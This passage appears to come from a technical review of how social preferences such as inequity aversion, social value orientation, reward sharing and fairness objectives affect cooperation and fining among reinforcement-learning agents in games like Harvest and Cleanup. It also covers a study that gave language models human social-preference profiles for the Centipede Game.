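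With all three changes, the gap in time-outs between low-paid and high-paid SVO agents disappeared, and the groups earned more and harvested more sustainably. Inequity-averse agents fired less, and the low-paid ones became active again. The changes also helped when every apple was worth the same but five agents had a wider beam. In that version, ordinary inequity aversion had widened the gap in returns between wide-beam agents and the rest. In versions of Coins with unequal agents, pairs learned more quickly to leave each other's coins alone.

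These results suggest that the harm came from the comparison, but Demir and colleagues tested all three changes together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. They set the agent-specific weights by hand for each game and suggest that future agents could learn them. The local version needs less shared information, but agents must still reveal how well they are doing.

Another weakness is that the scale reflects what an agent has experienced, which may differ from what it could have earned. Suppose rivals keep an agent out of every good patch, and its smoothed reward never rises above 0.5. Whenever it reaches 0.5, it gets the top score of 1, as though it were doing as well as possible. The rule can't distinguish an agent with low rewards from one that others have held back.

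Fines would distort the scale even more. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 2 and is now 1, which gives it a score of 0.5. If a rival fines it 50 points, its lowest value becomes −49, and once it recovers to 1, its score is 0.98. The agent's neighbors would then judge it to be doing very well, and those averse to earning less than others would have a reason to fine it again. This problem didn't arise in the study because its beam imposes no fines.

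### Language models given human answers

Researchers can also give a language model an orientation by describing one in its instructions. In October 2026, Saponara and colleagues tested this with eight models from the GPT-5, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75 percent of a pot and leaving the other player 25 percent. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If neither player has taken by the end of the sixth turn, both get nothing in one version and half the pot each in another.

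Without further instructions, most models behaved much more predictably than people do. Some took at nearly every turn, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split at the end. Saponara and colleagues then gave the models 56 sets of slider answers from human players, along with the resulting score and type, and told them either to act accordingly or to predict what such a person would do. The researchers weighted the results by how common each set of answers was among those players.

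This brought the models closer to human behavior. The average error fell by 25 percent in the version that ends with nothing and by 36 percent in the version that ends with an equal split. The largest improvement was about 70 percent. Models given more prosocial answers were generally less likely to take, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players.

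The models still matched human behavior poorly in many cases. In the version that ends with nothing, a player who decides every turn by a coin toss was closer to human behavior than six of the eight models. In the other version, GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human behavior, but it was one of three models that scored below 23 percent on a test of whether they understood the rules.

The models didn't seem to have a stable orientation of their own. Their own slider scores changed with the order of the options and with whether they were choosing for themselves or predicting a person's choice. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when asked to predict. The scores also didn't explain how the models had played the Centipede Game by default. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models can translate a described preference into matching choices without having lasting social preferences.

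The game couldn't have revealed spite, because taking raises a player's own payoff as well as limiting the other's. The only move that destroys points is passing on the last turn of the version where that leaves both players with nothing. The player who passes gives up 180 points to deny the other 60. Even a fully competitive player would take the 180 and finish 120 points ahead.

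## Populations with mixed social preferences

A preference that works well in one group can fail in another. A single envious agent was enough to make the apples last in Harvest, while guilt kept the river clean in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. In populations whose members care about one another to different degrees, generous agents often end up working for the others' benefit. Experiments support only part of the argument for remedying this by adding a few envious agents to police the group.

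### The same preference in different company

If a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma adds half of the other player's payoff to its own (a weight of 0.5), whether it should cooperate can depend on what the other player does. The table shows three versions of the game, with payoffs for a lone defector, two cooperators, two defectors and a lone cooperator, in that order.

| Payoffs | Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector | Best choice at a weight of 0.5 |
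|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Always cooperate |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Do the same as the other player |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Do the opposite |

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, fear is stronger than greed. A group of players with a weight of 0.5 could settle on either cooperation or defection, and either outcome would be stable. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* extends this result to players who don't know how altruistic the others are. Even if they share a correct belief about how common altruism is, fully cooperative and fully uncooperative outcomes can both be stable. Cooperation can also collapse if players lose confidence in a correct belief.

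In such games, one generous agent can make a large difference. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) tested pairs of learners in a game where they earned 2 each by hunting together and 1 by foraging, and a lone hunter did badly. Making one learner value its partner's reward was almost as effective as making both do so.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is stronger than fear. If two players both have a weight of 0.5, one then settles into cooperating and the other into defecting.

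The average preference in a population can also be misleading. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an average weight of 0.2, nobody cooperates if every player has the same weight, but half of them do if half have a weight of 0 and half 0.4. With an average of 0.4, everyone cooperates if the weights are equal, but only half do if half have a weight of 0 and half 0.8. Variation in weights therefore increases cooperation when the average is too low for a uniform population to cooperate, and reduces it when the average is high enough.

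### Thirty agents with different targets

In their 2020 experiments, McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target SVO and varied the average and spread of these targets across populations. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations of 30 agents, with four populations each at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the targets from bell curves with means from 15 to 75 degrees and standard deviations from 5.6 to 11.3 degrees. Five agents played in each episode.

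The table gives average group returns and equality scores. A score of 1 means that all agents earned the same, and 0 means that one agent earned everything.

| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
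| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75 degrees earned more than three times as much reward as uniform altruists, with far higher equality. In Harvest, the uniform altruists earned the most, but with very low equality. The Cleanup equality scores mean little where returns are close to zero, because the formula divides by the total reward.

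The Cleanup result doesn't show that the spread of preferences caused the higher equality. The experiment had no uniform population at 75 degrees, so the mixed population differed from the altruists at 90 degrees in its average preference as well as its spread. A target of 75 degrees corresponds to about one apple for the agent for every 3.7 that the others get on average, so the agent has a reason to eat as well as clean, and that alone might explain the higher equality.

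The only direct test of spread is at 45 degrees, where McKee and colleagues trained both mixed and uniform populations. The mixed populations earned about 98 points more in Harvest, but their returns had a standard deviation of 236, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing. Among the mixed populations in Harvest, a wider spread went with slightly higher earnings for the median agent when the average target was high (p = 0.03). McKee and colleagues found no such effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30).

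The mixed populations were also limited in variety, combining generous agents with very generous ones. With a mean of 75 degrees and the widest spread, only about one agent in 40 would have a target below 52 degrees. These populations therefore can't show how generous agents fare among selfish or spiteful ones.

### Workers and receivers

A population would get an equality score of 0.29 if 29 percent of its agents split all the reward evenly and the rest got nothing. McKee and colleagues conclude that the altruists had divided into two roles. Most did the work that benefits the group, while a smaller number took the apples, though they also had a target of 90 degrees. If every altruist left the apples for others, nobody would earn anything, so some had to act against their own preference.

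The reward formula can make both roles worthwhile. In Cleanup, a worker that eats nothing while others eat is at its target and has no penalty. A receiver is far from its target, but its penalty is at most about 0.16 points per step if the formula measures angles in radians. Eating one apple every six steps more than offsets that penalty.

The agents kept the same roles even when they played with different partners. If nine of the 30 agents were receivers, about one in seven randomly drawn groups would contain no receivers. The workers in those groups would have nobody to work for and would do badly unless they could switch roles.

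McKee and colleagues chose one successful mixed population for each game, with a mean target of 75 degrees and a standard deviation of 7.5, and recorded 100 episodes to see how the agents behaved. In Harvest, agents with higher targets more often left a patch's last apple and kept further away from others. In Cleanup, these agents removed more waste and more often went to the river while apples were still in view.

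McKee and colleagues describe beam use only in the selfish populations, which soon learned not to fire. They don't report how often altruists or mixed populations fired, or whom they hit. The mixed populations that earned 1,938.5 points may have done so with almost no fines, or they may have grown many more apples and lost part of the gain to fining.

### What selfish agents learn from generous ones

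Madhushani and colleagues tested whether different SVO angles lead to different behavior, using the angle to weight rewards. In their two-player games, agents collect green tokens to cooperate and red ones to defect, then fire a harmless beam that triggers a payoff based on what both are carrying. Four selfish agents trained together collected similar mixtures of tokens, while agents at −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees collected clearly different mixtures, with more cooperation at higher angles. In the five-player mushroom game, agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that feed others.

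The researchers then stopped these agents from learning and trained a selfish newcomer to do as well as possible against them. In Stag Hunt, the newcomer tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, where two defectors both get nothing, it tended to do the opposite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected, even against generous agents, because none of the agents responded to defection by cooperating less.

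Training against a diverse population didn't reliably prepare newcomers for unfamiliar partners either. In tests with such partners, scored from 0 to 1, newcomers trained against diverse agents did slightly better in Stag Hunt than those trained against selfish agents (0.876 vs. 0.856), but worse in Chicken (0.696 vs. 0.745) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 vs. 0.777).

Exploitation also appears when all the agents keep learning. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained groups of 16 agents that chose partners and played the Prisoner's Dilemma described in the opening section. Each group had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types. Some types learned from the pair's total payoff, others from how equal the two payoffs were, and others from a bonus for cooperating or defecting.

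When most agents valued the total payoff, about 70 percent of choices were cooperative, but the one selfish agent cooperated only about 10 percent of the time late in training. It cooperated about 40 percent of the time when most agents wanted equal payoffs. This may be because an agent that wants equality does best by matching its partner's choice, so defecting against it is less profitable.

Agents penalized for defecting against a cooperator earned less than any other type. They almost always cooperated, but they preferred partners that defected, because they could never break their rule when playing a defector. These partners exploited them. The game has no separate punishment action, and Tennant and colleagues note that the exploitation "is not penalized by anyone in the population."

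### Caring about neighbors in a network

Gao and Ventresca (2026) also used fines in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*. They placed agents in a social network and added the rewards of certain neighbors to each agent's own. The network determines whom an agent cares about, but doesn't restrict where it can go or whom it can hit. In a star network, for example, the hub cares about everyone, while each outer agent cares only about the hub.

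The table shows how often agents used the fining beam in Harvest when they cared about all their direct neighbors. Each cell gives the average for the best-connected agents, followed by the average for the others. The numbers are totals over training stages of different lengths, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Network of five agents | After random exploration | Middle of training | Last 40 percent of training |
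|---|---|---|---|
| House (two best-connected agents) | 2.1 / 4.3 | 57.9 / 51.4 | 19.9 / 9.7 |
| Wheel (one hub) | 1.2 / 2.8 | 46.4 / 25.6 | 16.6 / 7.3 |
| Star (one hub) | 1.2 / 23.0 | 503.2 / 117.2 | 18.5 / 19.3 |

On average, the best-connected agents fired less than the others at first and more later. In the star network, however, the hub's later firing varied between training runs. It fired more than any other agent in two of the five runs and less than any other in the other three. Gao and Ventresca interpret heavy firing by a hub as a selective sanction that protects the apples of the agents it cares about. They attribute the outer agents' firing in the other three runs to selfish competition.

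This interpretation is doubtful for several reasons. Gao and Ventresca counted shots, not hits or targets, and a miss carries no penalty. The hub of a star cares fully about every other agent, so each hit lowers its reward by 51 points and would have to save at least 51 apples for the hub to benefit. Firing was also very rare by the end. In related runs with similar late totals, the plotted averages stay within 0.15 shots per episode, or about one shot in seven episodes, which is hardly enough to keep selfish learners from overharvesting.

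Another version of the experiment put generous and selfish agents in the same group. Agents cared only about neighbors in the same triangle of mutual links, so those outside a triangle were selfish learners. In Cleanup, the outsiders never cleaned. In each triangle, some agents did almost nothing but clean, while others mostly harvested. In Harvest, the outsiders collected more apples and generally fired more than most triangle members.

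The network can also determine who becomes a worker. When agents cared about all their neighbors, the hub of the star cleaned the river and ate nothing in all five runs. When agents cared only about the neighbor that linked them to the network's most central agent, that central agent hardly cleaned and collected the most apples. Uniform altruists' preferences don't determine who takes which role, but here agents work if they care about many others and benefit if many others care about them.

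### Can a few envious agents protect a generous majority?

Generous agents are good at providing apples but poor at stopping free riders, while envious agents have a motive to fine anyone who gets ahead. A group with many generous agents and a few envious ones might therefore get the benefits of both. The crucial steps in this argument have not been tested, though some others have.

| Step | Basis |
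|---|---|
| A guilty group can keep the river clean without heavy fining | Experiment by Hughes and colleagues in Cleanup |
| Selfish agents can live off generous ones | Experiments by Tennant and colleagues and Gao and Ventresca |
| One envious agent can restrain four selfish ones | Experiment by Hughes and colleagues in Harvest |
| Envious agents would fine free riders and spare generous agents | Inference |
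| A few envious agents would not start a wider fight | Inference |

Envious agents respond to what others earn, regardless of what they contribute. Suppose two generous agents are cleaning the river and have smoothed rewards of 0. In the field, a generous agent and a free rider each have 2, and an envious agent has 1. The envious agent has as much reason to fine that generous agent as the free rider. Envy gives it no reason to fine the cleaners, but only because they earn less than it does. In a population of altruists, the envious agent would have the strongest reason to fine the receivers, whom the others are working for.

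Agents can learn to punish more selectively if their reward depends on what the target did. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), punishing an agent that had broken no rule reduced the reward of both punisher and target, and agents soon learned to do it less. The fining beam takes 1 point from its user whoever it hits, so an envious agent doesn't learn from that penalty to spare the innocent.

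Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a public record of who had punished whom and in what situation. Each agent learned to predict which behavior the group would punish and had a built-in motive to punish it too. In two games, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free riding and raised returns. Punishment here depends on conduct instead of earnings, but the agents also amplify patterns that arise by chance, so a group may enforce a norm that helps nobody.

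Adding a second envious agent creates a different problem, because the two can start the kind of fight described earlier, and generous agents can be harmed in it. Suppose two envious and three generous agents have 10 points each, and one envious agent accidentally hits the other. If the target's α is above about 0.09, it gains by hitting all four of the others in turn, including the three generous agents that played no part in the accident. Together with the accidental hit, this destroys 255 points.

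This example is only arithmetic. In experiments, groups of only envious agents sometimes fought and sometimes did well. It is unknown how many envious agents a generous group could tolerate.

Fines could also interfere with the guilt that makes the majority generous. When an envious agent fines a free rider, the free rider falls far behind everyone, including agents that never fired. With five agents, a β of 0.05 and the decay used earlier, a single hit costs a guilty agent that was level with the target about 5.7 points in discounted penalties. The same agent gains about 0.11 points when a poorer neighbor eats an extra apple. One fine therefore affects its reward as much as about 50 such apples, and could mask the signal that taught it to clean. Hughes and colleagues report no group that combines envious and guilty agents, so this prediction is untested.

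## Sharing rewards between agents

Envious agents gain when a richer agent loses, which can lead them to police a group but also to start fights. Reward sharing removes that direct gain because each agent learns from a fixed mixture of its own reward and the others' rewards. This strongly discourages fines, but it does much less to stop an agent from removing a rival to eat its apples. In one set of experiments, groups of agents that valued one another's rewards still fined each other heavily, and nobody has established why.

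### A fixed mixture

The version used here comes from Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. If there are n agents and Rᵢ is the reward of agent i, that agent learns from

Rᵢ′ = s × Rᵢ + (1−s)/(n−1) × Σ Rⱼ

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other agents, so it also receives part of each of their rewards. At s = 1, every agent is selfish. At s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, all agents learn from the group's average reward, which researchers call a team reward.

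The weight on each other agent's reward, relative to the agent's own, is (1−s)/((n−1)s). This is the w of the earlier sections, and it can't be negative when s is between 0 and 1. The rule is equivalent to the version of SVO that uses the angle as a weight, limited to angles from 0 to 90 degrees. An s of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, and the team reward in a group of five corresponds to about 76 degrees.

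A designer can apply the mixture only during training, or agents can actually transfer rewards to each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider the second case. Their agents agree once, before the game starts, to pass on fixed proportions of whatever they earn. The researchers argue that independent, self-interested agents have no reason to adopt a social preference, but may have a reason to sign a contract that leaves them all better off.

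The difference matters for an agent whose work earns no reward. Suppose one of seven agents cleans the river while the other six eat 100 apples each, and s is 0.25. If rewards are mixed only in training, the cleaner ends up with nothing. If the agents actually exchange rewards, the cleaner receives 75 points and each of the others finishes with 87.5.

### Fines become unattractive before removals do

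The table shows how much each of two ways of harming a rival changes the reward that an agent in a group of five learns from. The agent can hit the rival with the fining beam, or it can remove the rival and eat one apple the rival would have eaten.

| Share kept (s) | Weight on each other agent's reward | Fining a rival | Removing a rival and taking one apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
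| 0.6 | 0.1 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −10.2 | 0 |

Sharing also lowers the value of the agent's own apples, so its effect on fines is larger than it looks. At s = 0.6, an apple is worth 0.6 to the agent that eats it, so a hit is equivalent to losing 9.3 apples. At s = 0.2, it is equivalent to losing 51. By contrast, a stolen apple keeps five-sixths of the value of an ordinary one at s = 0.6, and becomes worthless only under a full team reward, because the agent then gets the same reward whoever eats the apple.

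The result is similar in the earlier time-out example, where the shooter gives up 0.6 apples and collects five. In a group of five, the shot is worthwhile for any s above about 0.22, so agents would have to share almost as much as under a team reward before they stopped removing each other for food.

In general, an action that benefits an agent at the others' expense stops being worthwhile once the others lose more than (n−1)s/(1−s) points for each point the agent gains. With five agents and an s of 0.6, this limit is 6. When an agent takes an apple from a rival, the rival loses exactly as much as the agent gains, which is far below the limit. The fining beam brings no direct gain, so any amount of sharing makes it less attractive.

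An agent that strips a patch usually destroys much more reward than it gains. In the earlier example, ten agents could share eight future apples equally if one of them left the last apple alone. If that agent eats it, it gets 0.2 apples more than its share would have been, and the others lose 7.2 between them. When s is below 0.8, each agent does better by leaving the apple. Moderate sharing therefore works well against overharvesting and fining, which destroy a lot of reward, but poorly against harm that mostly moves reward from one agent to another.

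### How much agents need to share

The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the dilemma is still resolved. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved when every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, if each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4(1−s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if s is below 0.75, so the self-interest level is 0.75. The token game that Teo gave to language models has a lower level of 0.4, because each token a player puts in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four players.

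Equal sharing can be inefficient in large groups. Willis and colleagues (2023) also let agents pass different proportions of their reward to different partners, and give an algorithm that finds the arrangement that produces cooperation while letting agents keep as much of their own reward as possible. They found that games that look alike can require very different amounts of sharing. In some games, the right arrangement makes larger groups no harder to bring to cooperation than small ones, but in others the agents must give away almost all their reward.

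This can happen in a made-up game where agents stand in a circle and each can give up 1 point to give 3 points to the neighbor on its right. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, helping is worthwhile for s below 0.43 in a group of five, but only below 0.03 in a group of 100. If each agent instead gives the rest to the neighbor on its left, the only one that can help it, helping is worthwhile in both groups for any s below 0.75.

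The circle is efficient but protects fewer agents, because each agent has a stake in only one neighbor and places no value on what happens to the others. An agent would still not benefit directly from fining those others, but if it had a time-out beam, it could remove them to get more food as readily as a selfish agent would.

Harvest and Cleanup have no simple payoff table, so Willis and colleagues estimated the games' self-interest levels by training agents. They first trained one selfish agent alone, then added other selfish agents until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but larger groups ate everything early and earned very little. The researchers then lowered s in steps while continuing to train the same agents, to find out when the agents would recover from their selfish habits. They repeated the process with five random seeds. The table shows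 the group's average reward over 2,000-step episodes near the point of recovery.

| Share kept (s) | Value of another's apple relative to one's own | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level was 0.29 to 0.33 in Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Cleanup, so agents had to give away about 70 percent of their rewards. Before sharing, three agents in one Cleanup run cleaned the river at the start of each episode and left as soon as apples appeared. With sharing, one of them became a full-time cleaner and ate nothing.

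These levels are less exact than those for simple games. The agents had trained for longer by the time they reached the lower values of s, so some of the recovery could be due to the extra training. When the researchers instead started from agents that had only played alone, groups also learned to cooperate with an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. Agents may therefore need to share more to unlearn selfish behavior than to avoid learning it.

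More sharing isn't always better. Groups trained at the self-interest level did better than groups trained on a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent has trouble learning which of its actions matter when most of its reward comes from what others do. Even the successful Harvest groups earned less than a single agent had earned alone, so all seven agents would have been better off if only one of them had harvested.

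The study doesn't report how often agents harmed each other, but the sharing levels give some idea of what motives for harm remain. At the Harvest level, an agent values a neighbor's apple at 0.4 of its own, so taking one from the neighbor is still worth 0.6 of an apple. Hitting the neighbor with the fining beam would reduce the agent's reward by the equivalent of 21 apples. Agents can share enough to stop stripping the patches and still have good reason to push each other out of them.

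### Stag hunts and learned mixtures

Sharing rewards also helps in games where the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of confidence in the other agents. In the stag hunts described in the previous section, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) had to change only one of the two agents to get almost the full benefit.

Suppose two agents that hunt together get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 percent likely to hunt. If it values both rewards equally, the required probability falls to 37.5 percent, because foraging would leave a hunting partner with −2. Sharing therefore makes agents willing to hunt with less evidence that their partner will, but it doesn't guarantee the hunt, since an agent that expects its partner to forage still does best to forage.

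In all these examples a designer chooses the mixture, but algorithms can also learn it. Willis and colleagues review methods that include D3C, which Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2022. D3C agents learn during training how much of one another's losses to take on as their own. The method is designed to improve the worst outcome the group could get stuck in. In other methods, agents exchange rewards with nearby agents or trade stakes in each other's future rewards on a market.

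Learned mixtures are convenient when nobody knows the self-interest level in advance. But they protect against spite only if no weight can become negative, because even a slightly negative weight can make firing the fining beam worthwhile. A designer who lets an algorithm search for the best mixture should therefore rule out negative weights beforehand.

### More apples, mostly for one agent

Besides inequity aversion, Mohamed and colleagues tested two preferences that resemble reward sharing. Their benevolent agents keep their full reward and add a small multiple of the others' average smoothed reward. Their SVO agents add a mixture of their own and the others' smoothed rewards, with weights set by the SVO angle. Neither is exactly the s mixture, because the agents give up none of their own reward.

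The table shows results from Harvest with seven agents that could see one another's true rewards. The second row is a control in which agents added only their own smoothed reward and ignored everyone else's.

| Learner (seven agents) | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest-earning agent | Average step at which agents ate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 ± 2 | 30.1 ± 0.2 | 27.9 ± 0.7 | 46 |
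| Own smoothed reward added | 302 ± 64 | 42.0 ± 6.9 | 31.2 ± 2.4 | 108 |
| Benevolent | 657 ± 86 | 5.6 ± 1.6 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 195 |
| SVO | 744 ± 128 | 26.5 ± 12.7 | 3.2 ± 7.6 | 349 |

Both preferences more than tripled the group's total points, and agents ate their apples much later in the episode. But in the benevolent groups, one agent earned about 560 of the 657 points. The other six earned about 16 each, roughly half as much as selfish agents. The poorer agents fared best in the control on both measures, even though its agents had no regard for one another.

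The six poor agents were probably holding back, as the workers did in McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations. If the rich agent had been keeping them away with fines, they would have had to eat about 50 apples to make up for each hit. A benevolent agent has little reason to object to this arrangement, since its reward formula values an apple that a neighbor collects regardless of how many that neighbor already has.

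Real payments would have made the outcome much fairer. If these seven agents had behaved the same way under a contract with an s of 0.29, the richest would have finished with about 175 points and each of the others with about 80, well above the 30 that selfish agents earned. Concentrated rewards are a bigger problem when the agents' rewards are mixed only in training.

Cleanup produced a similar split. In benevolent groups of five, the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Groups of seven earned 2,609 points in total, but two of their agents earned nothing. Mohamed and colleagues got a more even split by leaving each agent's reward unchanged and using the other agents' results only to adjust how strongly it reinforced its actions. With this method, groups of five earned 1,286 points instead of 1,530, and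 the poorest agent earned 83.

### Why benevolent agents might still fire

The same methods failed badly with nine agents in Harvest. The benevolent groups averaged −2,268 points and the SVO groups −1,720, which implies averages of at least 45 and 34 hits per episode. One or two very bad runs may account for most of the loss, as seems to have happened with the envious groups of seven.

Signs of trouble had already appeared with seven agents, where benevolent agents that had to estimate the others' rewards averaged −1,604 ± 4,721. These numbers are consistent with seven runs at about 390 and one at about −15,600. A result that low would require about 300 hits per episode.

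None of this follows from what the agents value. When a benevolent agent fires, it loses a point of its own, and a little more because its target is worse off. Mohamed and colleagues don't explain why these groups collapsed, and their experiments don't isolate a cause, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

Agents that had to estimate the others' rewards estimated them poorly in Harvest, so they may have misjudged how a hit affects its target. But the agents in the failed groups of nine saw the true rewards, so bad estimates can't fully explain the failures.

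The agents might also have fired to drive competitors out of a patch. They have little concern for any single rival, because the preference averages over eight others. With the weight that tuning selected in Cleanup for groups of seven (0.03) and the decay used earlier, hitting another agent in a group of nine lowers a benevolent agent's reward by the equivalent of fewer than three apples. Securing a good patch could be worth that loss. However, selfish agents have an even stronger motive to drive rivals away, and groups of nine selfish agents did not collapse.

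A third possibility is that the preference makes it harder to learn not to fire. All agents fire at random early in training, and a selfish agent only has to learn that it loses a point for each hit. A benevolent agent's reward also falls whenever any two other agents hit each other, and smoothing spreads each of these drops over dozens of steps. With nine agents firing, these drops could hide the penalty for its own shots. Wei and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in their agents, which learned slowly because the other agents' rewards were often unrelated to what each agent had just done.

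This would explain why larger groups did worse. It also fits the one social preference that avoided the collapse, a form of SVO with a limit on how much the other agents' results could count in each update. If the explanation is correct, the agents harmed each other needlessly but without ill will. To test it, researchers could switch the social term on only after the early random firing has died out. Mohamed and colleagues did delay it, but only for the first 20,000 of 5 million steps.

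The results of seven benevolent agents with memory and a limited view kept improving throughout 14 million steps of training, so the collapse doesn't seem inevitable even with a noisier task.

### Fairness without a reward for harm

Plain sharing is indifferent to who gets the apples, while envy makes an agent want to tear down whoever has the most. Wei and colleagues found a middle way by combining altruism with fairness. For two agents, the combined reward is

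u = (s × own^ρ + (1−s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ (rho) is 1, the combined rule is ordinary reward sharing. Lower values make the agent prefer equal outcomes. In Cleanup, the researchers used an s of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.2. Under ordinary sharing with the same s, an outcome where the agent gets nothing and its partner gets 30 points is worth 21 to the agent, while 15 points each is worth 15, so the agent prefers the unequal outcome. Under the combined rule, the unequal outcome is worth only 5 and the equal one is still worth 15.

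Unlike inequity aversion, this rule never raises the combined reward because someone loses points. If an agent has 10 points and its partner has 20, destroying 10 of the partner's points makes the outcome equal but lowers the agent's combined reward from 16.4 to 10. Extra points for the partner add less as the partner gets richer, but they always add something. The rule also applies the formula to the rewards that follow an action, so an agent that has just cleaned the river doesn't automatically count as poor.

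Wei and colleagues compared this rule with others in their harder version of Cleanup, with ten runs for each method.

| Learner (two agents) | Points per episode | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 120 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Equal sharing (s = 0.5) | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 |

With equal sharing alone, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Adding fairness led both agents to do some of each, and the group earned far more. The total amount of cleaning barely changed (0.28 and 0.30 on the researchers' scale), so the second group mainly used its cleaning better. In single runs of Harvest, equal sharing with fairness earned about 720 points, compared with 580 for equal sharing alone and 490 for selfish learning.

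When the researchers varied altruism and fairness separately in Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, while more fairness spread the work and rewards with little change in the amount of cleaning. In Harvest with five agents, fairness made little difference until they set it to an extreme value.

The researchers apply the formula separately to gains and losses, so it lowers an agent's reward less when a loss falls on one agent than when both share it. With the Cleanup settings, a loss of 50 points for the partner alone lowers the agent's reward by 8.4, while a loss of 25 points each lowers it by 25. Causing a loss is still never worthwhile in itself, but the formula, which is meant to promote fairness, is least fair when agents are fining one another.

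*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* extends the same idea to whole groups. All agents maximize one objective, in which an extra point is worth less the richer the agent receiving it. α sets how fast the value declines and doesn't measure envy. When α is 0, every point counts equally. When α is 1, a point for an agent with an expected return of 2 counts about ten times as much as a point for one with an expected return of 20. Every point has positive value, so destroying a rich agent's apples can't raise the objective, but moving an apple from a rich agent to a poor one can.

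In Harvest, the fair versions seemed to collect slightly more apples than versions that maximized the plain total, and generally divided the apples more evenly. In Cleanup, they collected only marginally more. Training became unstable at an α of 1.5 because the objective depended heavily on whichever agents were learning worst.

The beam use mentioned earlier looks less hostile given that all the agents in Cleanup were maximizing the same objective and none could gain at the group's expense. They kept firing 50 to 100 times per episode, but a hit only moved its target, so they had little reason to unlearn firing, and an occasional move may even have helped. In Harvest, agents went on firing under only two algorithms, one that maximized the plain total and one with an α of 0.5.

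The method can't be applied unchanged to a game with real fines, because its mathematics requires positive rewards and a 50-point penalty would break that assumption. Groups using the method were calm in Harvest, but that doesn't show how such agents would behave with a more destructive weapon.

### Free riders and outsiders

An agent that doesn't share can exploit those that do. If five agents earn 10 points each and all share with an s of 0.6, each ends up with 10. If one of them keeps everything it earns but still receives a share of the others' points, it gets 14 and the others get 9, so each agent does best when all the others share and it doesn't.

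Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, studied this problem in two simulated markets with 10, 50 or 100 agents. Each agent chose how much to produce, and overproduction drove down the price for everyone. Some agents could also give away part of their earnings, which the program divided equally among all the others. The more agents shared, the more the group earned, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. But agents that did not share earned more than those that did.

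Belzner and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to share is itself a social dilemma. Their agents made a single choice instead of learning how to act over a long game, so they could not respond to a defector by withdrawing their payments. The result still shows that self-interest can't be relied on to make agents share.

The objection is weaker if everyone has to take part. When all agents learn from the mixture and s is below the self-interest level, free riding lowers the free rider's own reward. A designer who trains the whole group can impose the rule. Independent agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them join, so nobody can collect payments without making them. Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce such a contract, but suggest that reputation might be enough in some settings and legal contracts might be necessary in others.

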